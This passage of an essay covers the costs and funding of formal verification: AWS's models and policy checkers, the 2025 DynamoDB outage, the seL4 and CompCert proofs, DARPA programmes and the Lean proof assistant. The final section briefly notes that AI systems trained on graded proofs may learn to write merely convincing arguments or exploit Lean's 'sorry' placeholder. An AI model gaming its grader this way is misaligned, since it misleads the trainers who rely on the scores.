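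The method found 16 bugs and added about 14% to the code, while Amazon Science says that conventional proofs would have increased its size two- to tenfold. Specialists wrote the first specifications, but by 2021 ordinary developers had written 18% of the total. AWS tests each new version in hundreds of millions of scenarios before deploying it. Amazon Science claims that this approach gives nearly all the benefits of proof, which seems too generous, because the scenarios are still a sample and could easily miss a bug that takes 35 steps to trigger, like the one in DynamoDB.

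AWS pays for full proofs where an error would breach security. One example is Firecracker, which, like Digital's cancelled VAX kernel, lets several operating systems share one computer. Its developers used the tool Kani to prove key properties of the code through which a customer's system communicates with the host. AWS runs Firecracker in its own data centres, so unlike Digital, it did not need to find buyers for a verified product.

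### Does correctness work save time?

Brooker and Desai say that formal methods speed up development as well as making services more reliable. Brooker also makes this claim in *Scaling Correctness*, an episode of The BugBash podcast. Their best examples concern performance. Computers in the Aurora database must exchange messages before committing a change, and engineers used models in P and TLA+ to work out how to cut this from two round trips to one and a half.

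AWS also found faster ways to run RSA, a common encryption method, on its own processors, increasing throughput by up to 94%. Engineers might have hesitated to use such intricate code without a proof that it was correct. They proved it with HOL Light, the proof assistant that John Harrison had used at Intel. Harrison co-wrote Amazon's 2024 account of the work.

These examples show that some projects benefited, but not that correctness work speeds development on average. Both writers worked on these methods at AWS, and they report no development times for comparable teams. If they are right, the case for paying is much stronger, because a company keeps the whole saving from faster software and can justify the expense without guessing the probability of a disaster.

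### Checks that customers can see

AWS's best-known formal tool, Zelkova, analyzes the policies customers write to control who may read or change their data. A mistake in a policy can make private files public. Zelkova translates a policy into logic and passes it to SMT solvers. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*.

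Suppose that a hospital wants only its own account, number 1111, to read its X-ray images. An employee who wants to block a former contractor's account, 2222, writes a policy that lets every other account read them. Zelkova uses a solver to look for a request that the policy allows from an account other than 1111. The solver finds that a request from 3333 qualifies, so strangers can read the images. If the employee changes the policy to allow only 1111, the two conditions contradict each other, and the solver proves that no such request exists, however many account numbers there are. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (All Things Distributed, 2019), which presented the tool to customers, notes that real policies also contain dates, network addresses and text patterns.

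The customer in this example knows which account to trust, but few customers could express that in logic. AWS took over the task in two ways. For a feature called Block Public Access, it wrote one definition of "public" for all customers. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) gives the main idea, which is that a policy should name a small number of trusted accounts, networks or users, and any other access counts as public. A separate service, IAM Access Analyzer, works out who can reach the data and shows the customer. According to *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, the customer then only has to say which access is intended. Access Analyzer summarises policies with a form of predicate abstraction, the central technique in SLAM.

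Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* reports that AWS uses logic solvers more than a billion times a day. That total includes large problems about AWS's own code and hardware as well as checks for customers, so it is a poor measure of how thoroughly AWS has verified its services. Zelkova guards against customers' own mistakes, while a model of DynamoDB guards against Amazon's, and customers can't tell whether a service has such a model. Commercial demand is therefore likely to be stronger for tools like Zelkova, because customers can see the warnings and would suffer the losses themselves.

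AWS applied proof to access decisions as well as to policies. In 2023 it released Cedar, a language for programmers to write permissions for their own applications. Its developers wrote one version of the software in Dafny, a language with built-in support for verification, and proved several security properties. Customers run a different version, written in Rust. AWS feeds the same requests to both and compares the answers, so the evidence for the Rust version comes from testing. AWS published the proofs and tests so that others could check them. It also used Dafny to rebuild the engine that decides whether to allow each request to AWS itself, and put the verified engine into service in 2024.

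### Who pays for the solvers

Zelkova used several solvers, including CVC4 and Microsoft's Z3, according to *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*. *A Versatile and Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* (Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) traces CVC4 and its successor, cvc5, to a 1996 program. Barbosa, Barrett and their fourteen co-authors all worked at universities, in the United States, Brazil, Britain and Israel. The core of cvc5 is a modified copy of MiniSat, the Swedish solver whose co-author rewrote Jasper's proof engine.

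Amazon contributes some money to research in this field. *Flexible Proof Production in an Industrial-Strength SMT Solver* (2022) describes how to make a solver produce a proof that other software can check. It acknowledges a gift from AWS as well as public money, in the form of a contract from the Office of Naval Research and grants from the National Science Foundation and the United States–Israel Binational Science Foundation. Amazon also gives research awards to academics. Its total contribution may be large, but the company does not seem to publish a figure.

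Even if it acted only in its own interest, a company of Amazon's size would have some reason to help improve solvers that every competitor can use for free. In an invented example, if each solver call takes one second on a processor that costs three cents an hour, a billion calls a day would cost about $3 million a year. A solver that needed 10% less time would save about $300,000 a year, enough to pay one researcher.

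AWS also recruits researchers. Besides Cook and de Moura from Microsoft, it hired Michael Hicks, a former University of Maryland professor who worked on Cedar. Several researchers did much of their work on *SMT-D* (2024), which describes how solvers running on many machines can share what they learn, as interns at AWS. But Brooker and Desai complain that even good universities rarely teach basic formal reasoning, which makes it hard for new graduates to use the tools.

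### The October 2025 outage

On the night of 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's northern Virginia region could no longer find DynamoDB. The fault was in the system that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. A program called the Planner regularly issues a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans, so that the work can continue if one or two copies fail. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains what went wrong. The plan numbers below are illustrative.

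1. One Enactor picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in use. It is, so the Enactor goes ahead, but another copy keeps getting in first and it has to wait.
2. The Planner issues many more plans. A second Enactor installs plan 145 and starts to delete very old plans.
3. The slow Enactor finally gets its turn and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. It does not repeat its check, which is now out of date.
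4. The second Enactor deletes plan 110 because it is so old. DynamoDB's directory entry is now empty.

The next plan should have repaired the entry, but each update also had to save the previous plan in case an operator wanted to go back to it, and there was no previous plan left to save. Every Enactor got stuck, and engineers had to restore the entry by hand.

Nobody had made a formal model of this system. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said in a talk that the team had many models of other parts of the database (Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, an automatically generated transcript). After the outage, his colleagues modelled the system in TLA+ with help from Amazon's AI assistant. They found that the original design was correct and that small later changes to the code had introduced the fault. Howard concluded that a model made at the start would not necessarily have helped. *AWS re:Invent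 talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, goes further and says that modelling the original design would not have caught the fault.

That is true of a model that engineers write once and put away. Newcombe and colleagues had recommended keeping models and using them to check later changes, which in several cases had stopped serious bugs from reaching customers. An up-to-date model of the DNS system might have exposed the fault, but only if the engineers had recognised their small changes as changes to the design.

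Such a model would also have needed the right level of detail. Younas (2025) reproduced the race outside Amazon with Spin, another model checker, but acknowledged that he already knew what had gone wrong. In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), Demirbas had ChatGPT translate that model into TLA+. The translation treated everything an Enactor does with a plan as a single step that no other Enactor could interrupt, so the fault could not occur. The fault appeared when Demirbas split the work into separate steps for receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

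Howard's team also had the AI assistant compare its model with the code that ran on the day of the outage. The assistant found the differences that mattered, and some that were only simplifications in the model. The engineers corrected the code and repeated the comparison before turning the system back on. If this works reliably, keeping models up to date will take much less work. But an assistant's judgement that code matches a model is not a proof, and this one had mistaken an effect of the outage for its cause when it analysed the logs.

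DynamoDB was working again in less than three hours, but the disruption to AWS lasted more than fourteen. The system that manages the computers AWS rents out depends on DynamoDB. When the database came back, so many machines needed to renew their registration at once that registrations expired before the system could finish processing them, which created more work. In 2015 Newcombe and colleagues had said they did not know how to model this kind of overload. Brooker and Desai say that AWS now simulates it, but that the tools are immature and expensive to use.

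Howard lists DynamoDB's priorities as security, durability (not losing data), availability and speed, in that order. This may explain why the team had modelled replication and not the DNS system, whose failure makes data unreachable but does not destroy it. The outage still disabled the messaging service Signal for hours (heise online, *AWS Outage*, 2025). Most of Signal's users buy nothing from AWS, so AWS has little reason to consider their losses unless Signal threatens to switch providers.

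## The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler

Amazon reserves full proofs for small, critical pieces of its code. In the 2000s, researchers in Australia and France set out to verify two complete programs that other software depends on: seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler for the C language. Public money paid for most of the work on both.

### From specification to C code

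seL4 is a microkernel: it keeps only essential functions in the kernel and runs drivers, which caused so many Windows crashes, outside it as ordinary programs. A program can use a piece of memory or send a message only if it holds the right capability, an unforgeable token tied to one object and to certain uses of it.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first full proof that a general-purpose kernel's code meets its specification. They used the proof assistant Isabelle and described the kernel at three levels of abstraction.

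1. The abstract specification covers what each request to the kernel does, but not how.
2. The detailed design adds data structures and algorithms. Programmers wrote it as a prototype in the language Haskell, which they could run in a simulator, and a tool translated the prototype into Isabelle.
3. The C code does the same job quickly. Programmers wrote it by hand, following the prototype.

The verifiers proved that the design permits everything the C code can do, and that the abstract specification permits everything the design can do, a relationship researchers call refinement. For example, when the kernel has to choose which program to run next, the abstract specification lets it choose any program that is ready. The design searches a list and takes the first ready program with the highest priority, and the C code finds that program by following addresses in memory. One proof shows that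 the specification always allows the design's choice. Another shows that the addresses in the C code lead to the same program as the design's list. The verifiers did this for every kind of request and interrupt, showing each time that if two levels agree before the kernel handles it, they agree afterwards.

The verifiers proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80% of the effort of connecting the design to the specification. For example, the list of programs links each entry to the next and previous ones, and a stray write anywhere in the kernel could break a link, so the verifiers had to check that no operation does so. When the team later redesigned the scheduler so that its list would contain only programs ready to run, proving the new code and the new invariant took nine person-months.

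If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out crashes, endless loops inside the kernel and attacks that overflow its memory buffers. The proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 found through student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another type of chip before verification began in earnest. In one case, the hardware returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but a line of the kernel checked for 0. Many of the other defects were simple typing errors, some serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

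### From C code to the binary

The proof about the C code still assumed that the compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team removed this assumption without verifying a compiler. A tool translates both the C code and the compiled binary into a common form, and SMT solvers, including Z3, check that the two behave alike. The team found no compiler errors this way, although it had run into some earlier and worked around them. The solvers work outside Isabelle, so anyone relying on this check has to trust them too.

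The team also proved security properties, including integrity, which means that a program can't change data it has no permission to change. They proved integrity for the abstract specification, and refinement guarantees that it also holds for the C code. The proof took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of the effort they would have expected for a proof directly on the C code.

Confidentiality was harder because refinement does not automatically preserve it. If the specification lets the kernel run either of two programs, a kernel that chooses according to a secret bit still meets the specification. Another program could learn the bit by watching which one runs. The team spent 40.7 person-months on confidentiality, including 18.5 on removing such choices from the specification and repairing the earlier proofs.

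The proofs still assume that the hardware, the start-up code, the handling of the processor's caches and a few hundred lines of assembly language are correct. They also do not cover timing channels, in which a program infers a secret from how long an operation takes.

### What the proof cost

The table combines line counts from the 2009 paper with the effort reported in 2014.

| Part of the work | Lines | Person-years |
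|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 0.3 |
| Haskell prototype | 5,700 | 2 |
| Detailed design in Isabelle | 13,000 | 0.2 |
| C code | 8,700 | 0.2 |
| Proof: design meets specification | 110,000 | 8 |
| Proof: C code meets design | 55,000 | 3 |
| General tools and libraries | – | 9 |

The total is 22.7 person-years. All the Isabelle text, including libraries and generated proofs, came to 200,000 lines in 2009, and later work raised it to 480,000 by 2014. At 220 working days a year, the 11 person-years of proof specific to seL4 covered 3.6 lines of C a day, which is within the two to six lines a day estimated for Gypsy in the 1980s. The seL4 verifiers worked at about the same rate, but they proved much more, and they did so for ordinary C code that manipulates memory directly.

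Klein and colleagues put the cost at $362 per line of C, or about $3.1 million. They estimated that an experienced team could build and verify a similar kernel in eight person-years, for $127 a line. They cited an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for certification at EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer security evaluation. Even the highest level, EAL7, does not require a formal link between the design and the code. The 2009 paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000 a line, or $87 million for seL4. The 2014 paper corrected this as "an embarrassing typo", and the research group, Trustworthy Systems, now gives $8.7 million.

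The comparison favours proof but may overstate its advantage. The team's figures imply that a person-year cost about $139,000. At the $300,000 assumed earlier for Intel, seL4 would have cost $6.8 million, or about $780 a line. The comparison also relies on a rule of thumb, which is a weak benchmark, and the $362 a line did not include certification. Proof still cost more than ordinary development. *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog of the group's founder, Gernot Heiser, reports that Pistachio, an unverified kernel built in similar circumstances, cost a third to a half as much as seL4.

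seL4 remained fast despite being verified. It delivers a basic message between programs in 227 processor cycles, against 206 for a comparable unverified kernel. A 1970s verification attempt at the University of California, Los Angeles, had simplified its kernel so much for the sake of proof that it ran about ten times slower.

Changes to seL4 also require changes to the proof. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and about a week to verify. Another change altered less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and took a person-year to verify. The team could not reliably predict how much work verifying a change would take. In return, it no longer had to fix ordinary programming errors in the verified code.

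The Australian government and the Australian Research Council paid for the research through NICTA, a national computing research centre that worked with the University of New South Wales (UNSW). The nine person-years spent on tools and libraries count as research, and other teams could use the results. The rest of the work applied those tools to one kernel, seL4, which anyone has also been able to use since it became open source in 2014.

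### Hackers against a helicopter

The proofs soon attracted US military funding. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, write in *The HACMS program* (2017) that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to the agency's decision to fund it. The programme aimed to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely.

DARPA first hired a red team of professional hackers and gave them six weeks with the original vehicles and their source code. They took control of a small quadcopter in flight by making it ignore its operator and crashing the operator's computer. They also broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

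In the first phase, researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code, much of it in programming languages that rule out memory errors. They proved that the quadcopter would discard any command that lacked valid credentials. The red team had another six weeks and full access to the code, but failed to break in.

seL4 came in during the second phase. The quadcopter's mission computer, which talks to the ground, now ran two separate compartments. One held the security-critical code. The other held the Linux operating system and camera software, which nobody had verified. DARPA gave the red team administrator access to the Linux compartment, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded there. The hackers destroyed the camera software during a flight, but they could not escape from the compartment or affect the flying.

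The seL4 team's account, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, explains why most of the software did not need a proof. The only route from the radio to the flight controls passed through a small component that checked each command's credentials. seL4 kept other components from reading this one's keys or bypassing it. The designers therefore had to trust the kernel, its configuration and the small component, but not Linux.

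Boeing's engineers applied the same idea to the helicopter in stages. They first ran the existing mission software unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself but let them split the software into isolated parts with few connections between them. Then they rewrote the most sensitive parts to run directly on seL4 and left the camera software in its Linux compartment. In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. Some subsystems failed, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

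The red team's results are among the best evidence that formal methods can prevent attacks, because the same kind of team had broken into the original vehicles. But the results come only from tests, which excluded radio jamming, hardware faults and physical attacks. The seL4 team acknowledged that it had no single theorem covering the security of the whole aircraft. DARPA later invited attendees at the hacker conference DEF CON to attack the quadcopter, and they failed too, as Gernot Heiser (2021) told the seL4 mailing list.

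HACMS mainly paid for better tools and for applying existing proofs to military vehicles. Its managers hoped that the armed forces would start requiring proofs in their contracts, and that suppliers would then use their new skills on civilian products such as insulin pumps. The Orange Book's backers had hoped for something similar in the 1980s.

### Why Australia stopped paying

In 2015, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, absorbed NICTA into its computing division, Data61. CSIRO disbanded the seL4 group in May 2021. Trustworthy Systems (2021) said the group had already shrunk from more than 50 people to fewer than 20 in two years, although it brought in millions of dollars a year from clients such as DARPA and the German company HENSOLDT Cyber.

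A CSIRO spokesperson told iTnews that seL4 was "a mature area of technology" with good support elsewhere (*Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*). In June, CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, gave senators further reasons for dismantling the group, which Sadler reported in *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*. Marshall saw little prospect of building an Australian industry on seL4 because it was open source. He also did not think the group could form a viable company in Australia, and he said CSIRO wanted to concentrate on AI.

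Heiser disputed almost all of this in *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (2021). Marshall had described seL4 as a breakthrough of the early 2000s that NICTA licensed to Qualcomm for a one-off fee. Heiser pointed out that the kernel Qualcomm licensed was an older, unverified one, and that the seL4 proof dated from 2009. He said the group had produced several start-ups, one of them only weeks earlier, and that the problem of timing channels was far from solved. He also argued that a national AI strategy needed seL4, since companies developing self-driving cars were adopting it to protect their systems from hackers.

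Heiser had a stake in the outcome, but he was right about the history, and the gaps in the proof support his view that research remained to be done. Marshall's point about national benefit is harder to dismiss. The carmakers Heiser cited as seL4 users, Li Auto and NIO, are both Chinese, and his other examples included Boeing's helicopter and an American self-driving company. Australia did benefit, since its army used secure communication devices built on seL4, but much of the value went abroad. A country that judges research by what it earns at home faces the same problem as a firm whose competitors can use its discoveries for free, and it may see the spillovers that justify public funding as a reason to withdraw it.

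Foreign organisations valued the seL4 team as well as its software. InnovationAus' *China, Singapore line up for dumped CSIRO seL4 team* reported that Li Auto was thought to want the whole team, and that Singapore's research agency was also interested. UNSW funded the group for six months, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. InnovationAus reported that this kept most of the group together, including more than a dozen people from CSIRO and about as many already at the university.

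The group had prepared for a wider base of support by helping to launch the seL4 Foundation in 2020. Its founding members included Data61, UNSW, HENSOLDT Cyber and three smaller companies (CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation*). The foundation lets companies share the cost of maintaining seL4, though they can use the kernel without joining. New research contracts then came from the Swiss company Neutrality, which wanted to protect the communications of humanitarian organisations (Trustworthy Systems' *New partnership formed to protect human rights organisations from cyber-attacks*, 2021), and from a research centre in the United Arab Emirates (iTnews' *Australian developed secure microkernel takes to the skies*). DARPA also continued to pay, and its current programme, PROVERS, supports a team led by Collins Aerospace that includes the UNSW group and Proofcraft, a company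 that leading seL4 verifiers founded in 2021.

### What CompCert guarantees

The seL4 team checks what an ordinary compiler produces for one program, the kernel. Xavier Leroy, a researcher at the French institute Inria, wanted a compiler that was correct for every program, so that nobody would have to check its output.

He proved, roughly, that a program compiled by CompCert behaves as its source does. "Behaviour" here means the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it stops or runs for ever. It does not include speed or memory use. The compiler can replace "x × 2" with "x + x" or delete a calculation whose result the program never uses, because neither change affects behaviour in this sense.

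The C language sometimes permits several behaviours. If a program adds the results of two functions that each print a word, C does not specify which word appears first. CompCert may choose either order, but the compiled program may not print one word twice. CompCert's theorem is therefore a refinement, like those for seL4, meaning that the source permits everything the compiled program does.

CompCert's correctness theorem does not cover programs with errors whose behavior C leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of an array. It also allows the compiler to reject programs, and even a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Users have to check for themselves that CompCert accepts their code and that the compiled code runs fast enough.

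CompCert translates a program in more than ten steps, through intermediate languages that become gradually more like machine code. Leroy proved separately that each step preserves the program's behaviour. Together, these proofs show that the final version behaves like the original.

For some compilation steps, it is easier to check the result than to prove that the method is correct. A processor has only a few registers, its fastest storage locations, and the compiler has to decide which variables share them. In CompCert, an unverified routine assigns variables to registers, and a verified one checks that no variable overwrites another that the program still needs. A bad assignment may make compilation fail but cannot produce a wrong program. LCF protects its theorems in a similar way.

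Leroy wrote the compiler and its proof in Rocq (then named Coq), which generated the executable version. Fisher and colleagues put the combined code and proof at 42,000 lines and the effort at three person-years, much less than for seL4. They offer two likely reasons. A compiler's correctness can be defined briefly, mostly in terms of the meanings of the source and target languages, whereas a kernel's specification has to cover every service the kernel provides. A compiler also divides into independent steps, while the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another.

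Programs compiled with CompCert ran about twice as fast as those from the popular compiler GCC with its optimisations switched off. They ran 7% slower than programs compiled at GCC's first optimisation level and 12% slower than those compiled at its second.

### Testing a proved compiler

In 2011 John Regehr and his colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs that avoid behavior the language leaves undefined. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. The outputs should all match, so if one differs, at least one compiler is wrong.

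Csmith exposed 325 bugs in various compilers. Some were in CompCert, but outside the verified part. They were either in the front end, which reads the source text and had not yet been verified by Leroy, or came from a mistake in the model of the hardware. Regehr's group tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no bugs in its middle stages, where most optimisation happens, although every other compiler the group tested had bugs there.

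This is unusually good evidence for the value of proof, since the testers were independent and ran the same test on verified and unverified compilers. The bugs in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover, as were those in Intel's Core i7. Inria has since extended the proof to parts of the front end.

### Who paid for CompCert, and who bought it

Researchers at Inria, a public institute, began the Rocq proof assistant in 1984 and developed it for two decades before Leroy started CompCert. France's national research agency supported CompCert with grants. Without Rocq, a customer who wanted only a verified compiler would have had to pay for a proof assistant as well. Others have since used Rocq for mathematics, cryptography and file systems.

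Inria publishes CompCert's source code, which researchers can use for free. Commercial users must buy a licence from AbsInt, a German company that makes tools for analysing programs. The licence fees capture some of the kind of value that seL4's users get for free, though they also deter companies that would benefit from CompCert but won't pay for it.

Most software companies are content with free compilers, but companies that write software for aircraft and nuclear plants are natural customers for a CompCert licence. Airbus studied CompCert for flight-control programs. Manufacturers of such programs often switch off a compiler's optimisations so that engineers can match each piece of machine code to the source, but this makes the software slower. A verified compiler could let them switch some optimisations back on. MTU Friedrichshafen, a German engine maker, used CompCert for software that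 controls emergency generators at nuclear power stations.

These companies may have little to fear from compiler bugs because their ordinary testing is already thorough. They buy better evidence partly because a regulator has to approve the product.

### How certification creates buyers

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that an aircraft's software is fit to fly. It assigns software to one of five levels according to the harm a failure could cause. At level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, the developer has to trace every requirement to the code and produce extensive evidence from reviews and tests.

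DO-178C came out in 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which lets a developer use proof instead of some of the usual reviews and tests. The developer has to justify the method, state its assumptions and show that it cannot classify a faulty program as correct. The developer must still run some tests on the real computer. The previous version of the standard mentioned formal methods only as an alternative that each developer had to justify to the authorities.

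An aircraft maker can't sell an uncertified aircraft, so it has to pay for evidence whether or not it expects a defect. A proof can therefore be worth buying just because it replaces more expensive tests and reviews. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests and reviews of a flight-control program cost $5 million, and that a $2 million proof would replace $2.5 million worth of that work. The manufacturer would save $500,000 even if the proof revealed no defects.

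The Orange Book also created a certificate, but purchasing officers could waive it and buy a cheaper system. An airline can't waive certification. Every manufacturer competing for its order has to meet the same standard, so one that pays for safety evidence doesn't lose the sale to a rival that skipped it. Certification also protects passengers, who don't buy the software directly and couldn't judge its quality.

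Regulation creates demand for whatever evidence regulators accept, which need not be proof. A manufacturer will keep using tests if they are cheaper, even where a proof would be better evidence of safety. Certifiers can also be slow to accept new methods. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues reported that work to qualify CompCert for aviation was still under way, more than a decade after Leroy started CompCert. They thought that some of the money spent on existing certification procedures could go to verification instead, which might improve quality and even lower costs.

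For most other software, no regulator requires such evidence, and Fisher and colleagues note that society has traditionally not held software authors responsible for flaws. They expected full proof to remain too expensive for some industries unless regulation, liability or insurance required it. They also thought verification could become a very good investment if companies in certain industries had to pay for damage from faulty code.

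Buyers of certified software have helped pay for using and maintaining CompCert, but only after the French state had paid for the Rocq proof assistant and most of the research. A firm that needs a certificate within three years can't wait for someone to develop a proof assistant first.

### The Pentagon tries again

American defence agencies are now paying to make these methods easier to use. DARPA's *Show Us the Proof* (2023) announced PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), a three-phase, 42-month programme. It is meant to give ordinary programmers tools for designing software that is easy to verify, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when the code changes. As in HACMS, a red team will attack the results, but this time a separate research centre will also measure how well the tools work.

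One contract, worth $6 million, went to the defence company BAE Systems (2024). BAE must supply a realistic military system for trying out the tools, and its engineers will tell the toolmakers what is hard to use. At $300,000 per person-year, $6 million would pay for 20 person-years, about as much labour as Intel spent verifying the Core i7's execution cluster. The contract funds a trial by non-specialists, which most earlier tools lacked. Developing new logic is not part of the contract, though the trial could show researchers which problems to work on.

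The larger difficulty is getting military projects to use what DARPA has already funded. The Senate Armed Services Committee has directed the Pentagon to produce a strategy for this. *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a set of slides from the Pentagon's research office, reports that DARPA has passed formal methods to military procurement projects more than 20 times. It also describes pilot projects that are to collect evidence over a longer period, from 2025 to 2028, and a separate scheme that pays companies to test whether the methods make commercial sense.

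Shull lists the obstacles as a shortage of experts, the difficulty of fitting new tools into existing projects, a lack of official guidance and a mistaken belief that formal methods are too slow and expensive. His office is considering a five-level scheme to make adoption easier. At the lower levels, contractors would use largely automatic tools to map a system's structure, describe its valid inputs and show that it is free of memory errors. Only the top two levels would require proofs of chosen properties or of full correctness. Many projects could benefit from the lower levels alone, which are closer to Microsoft's narrow driver checks than to the seL4 proof.

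In 2025 the Pentagon's procurement office assessed a product that had used formal methods under realistic conditions. It found "positive impacts to cost, quality, and schedule", according to Shull, but the slides include no figures, product name or comparison project. The finding may be correct, and it agrees with what Amazon's engineers say about their own work, but it is too vague for a programme manager to use in setting a budget. Shull's office is still deciding which measures of cost and benefit to collect, and in May 2026 it was asking outside experts how the government would know whether a security upgrade based on these methods had worked.

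## Lean: from a Microsoft research project to philanthropy and venture capital

DARPA's contracts for easier proof tools are small compared with the private money now going into formal verification. Axiom, Harmonic, &Truth and Pramaana, four young companies that use AI to write proofs, have raised about $650 million in total. All four rely on Lean, a free proof assistant that Microsoft started, volunteers expanded and charities now help to maintain.

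### Microsoft and the mathematicians

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, after co-writing the SMT solver Z3. According to a talk by the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO, 2026), the non-profit that now develops Lean, Z3 had helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects but was too brittle for proofs about whole programs. A small edit to the code could disrupt the solver's search and cause a proof that had worked before to fail. De Moura wanted to combine Z3's kind of automation with a proof assistant that a person could guide.

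De Moura recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that proving a program correct at Microsoft cost ten times as much as writing it, so it made sense only for critical code such as cryptography. He did not expect leading mathematicians to use Lean, but many did. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University worked with him early on on a mathematical library. Lean's main library, Mathlib, now holds more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, many of them volunteers. If each had given one month, their work would total more than 60 person-years.

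In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, challenged Lean's users to check a theorem of his that he still slightly doubted. A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed it with only minor corrections. They did this without fully understanding the proof, because Lean kept track of what remained to be shown. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had thought in 1979 that mathematicians would trust a proof only by absorbing it.

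### Donors take over

The first large gift came from Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano blockchain. He gave $20 million for a centre led by Avigad that would develop Lean's library and teaching materials, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Receives $20 Million to Establish Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics* (2021).

Lean itself also needed better automation, more speed and easier commands. The Sloan Foundation (2023) judged universities badly suited to such work, and gave $1,967,868 to Convergent Research, a non-profit that sets up "focused research organizations" (FROs). Each one employs a full-time team on a single problem for a few years and then disbands. The Lean FRO (2023) announced its launch in July 2023 with a five-year mission, and thanked Sloan, the Simons Foundation International and the philanthropist Richard Merkin.

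In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave another $10 million, split equally between the Lean FRO and Mathlib (Renaissance Philanthropy, *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*). The Lean FRO's half is for making Lean easier to use. According to slides by de Moura, this money supports five engineers for three years, or about $330,000 per engineer each year. Mathlib's half pays for editorial support and infrastructure alongside the volunteers' work.

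XTX Markets also finances the AI for Math Fund, which has awarded $18 million to 29 projects, 14 of which involve Lean. According to the Human Computation Institute, one of its grantees, the fund supports work that matters to the whole field but that no single laboratory has an incentive to do. This criterion applies Arrow's argument about basic research.

Amazon contributes by employing people who work on Lean. By 2025 de Moura was both a senior principal applied scientist at AWS and chief architect of the Lean FRO (de Moura 2025, *Verified Collaboration*). AWS uses Lean in a service that lets companies analyse data without exposing individuals. The service adds random noise to its answers, and a subtle error in generating the noise could reveal somebody's data. Jean-Baptiste Tristan's SampCert project proved the noise generator correct in more than 12,000 lines of Lean. The generator also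 runs over twice as fast as a comparable unverified library on one of the two main kinds of noise.

The Lean FRO had 20 engineers by June 2026. At the $300,000 per person-year assumed earlier for Intel, they would cost $6 million a year.

### Why a proof checker is useful for training AI

Lean became valuable to AI companies because it can mark an AI system's work automatically. Step 2 of Hoare's division proof, the claim that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant, can be stated in Lean like this:

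```
theorem one_pass (x r y q : Nat)
    (h1 : x = r + y * q) (h2 : y ≤ r) :
    x = (r - y) + y * (1 + q)
```

Here h1 is the invariant before the pass, h2 is the loop's test, and the last line is what must follow from them.

Suppose an AI system attempts 100 proofs. Some can't succeed because they never use h2. Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0 in the natural numbers, so without h2 the claim is false whenever y is larger than r. Others multiply out the bracket wrongly. Lean accepts three proofs and rejects 97. The training program gives each accepted proof a score of 1 and each rejected one a 0, then adjusts the system to write proofs like the successful ones more often. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and no mathematician has to read any of the attempts.

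Lean can automatically check the proofs an AI system writes during training. Proofs in English are harder to grade, because a person is too slow to check millions of them and a system graded by another AI model may learn to write arguments that only sound convincing. Lean's small core is much harder to fool, though trainers have to watch for "sorry", a word that Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing step. The company Runtime Verification promises "no sorry left behind" in the Lean proofs it produces for customers.

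Harmonic uses Lean to score proofs in this way, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*. Axiom uses passing proofs as new training examples.

The score shows only that the system proved the statement it was given. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Its proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean, and community members confirmed it with checkers they had built. Mathematicians still disagree about whether the theorem answers the original question. This difficulty is worse for software, because few programs have a specification as carefully worded as a famous mathematical problem.

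### Axiom, Harmonic and &Truth

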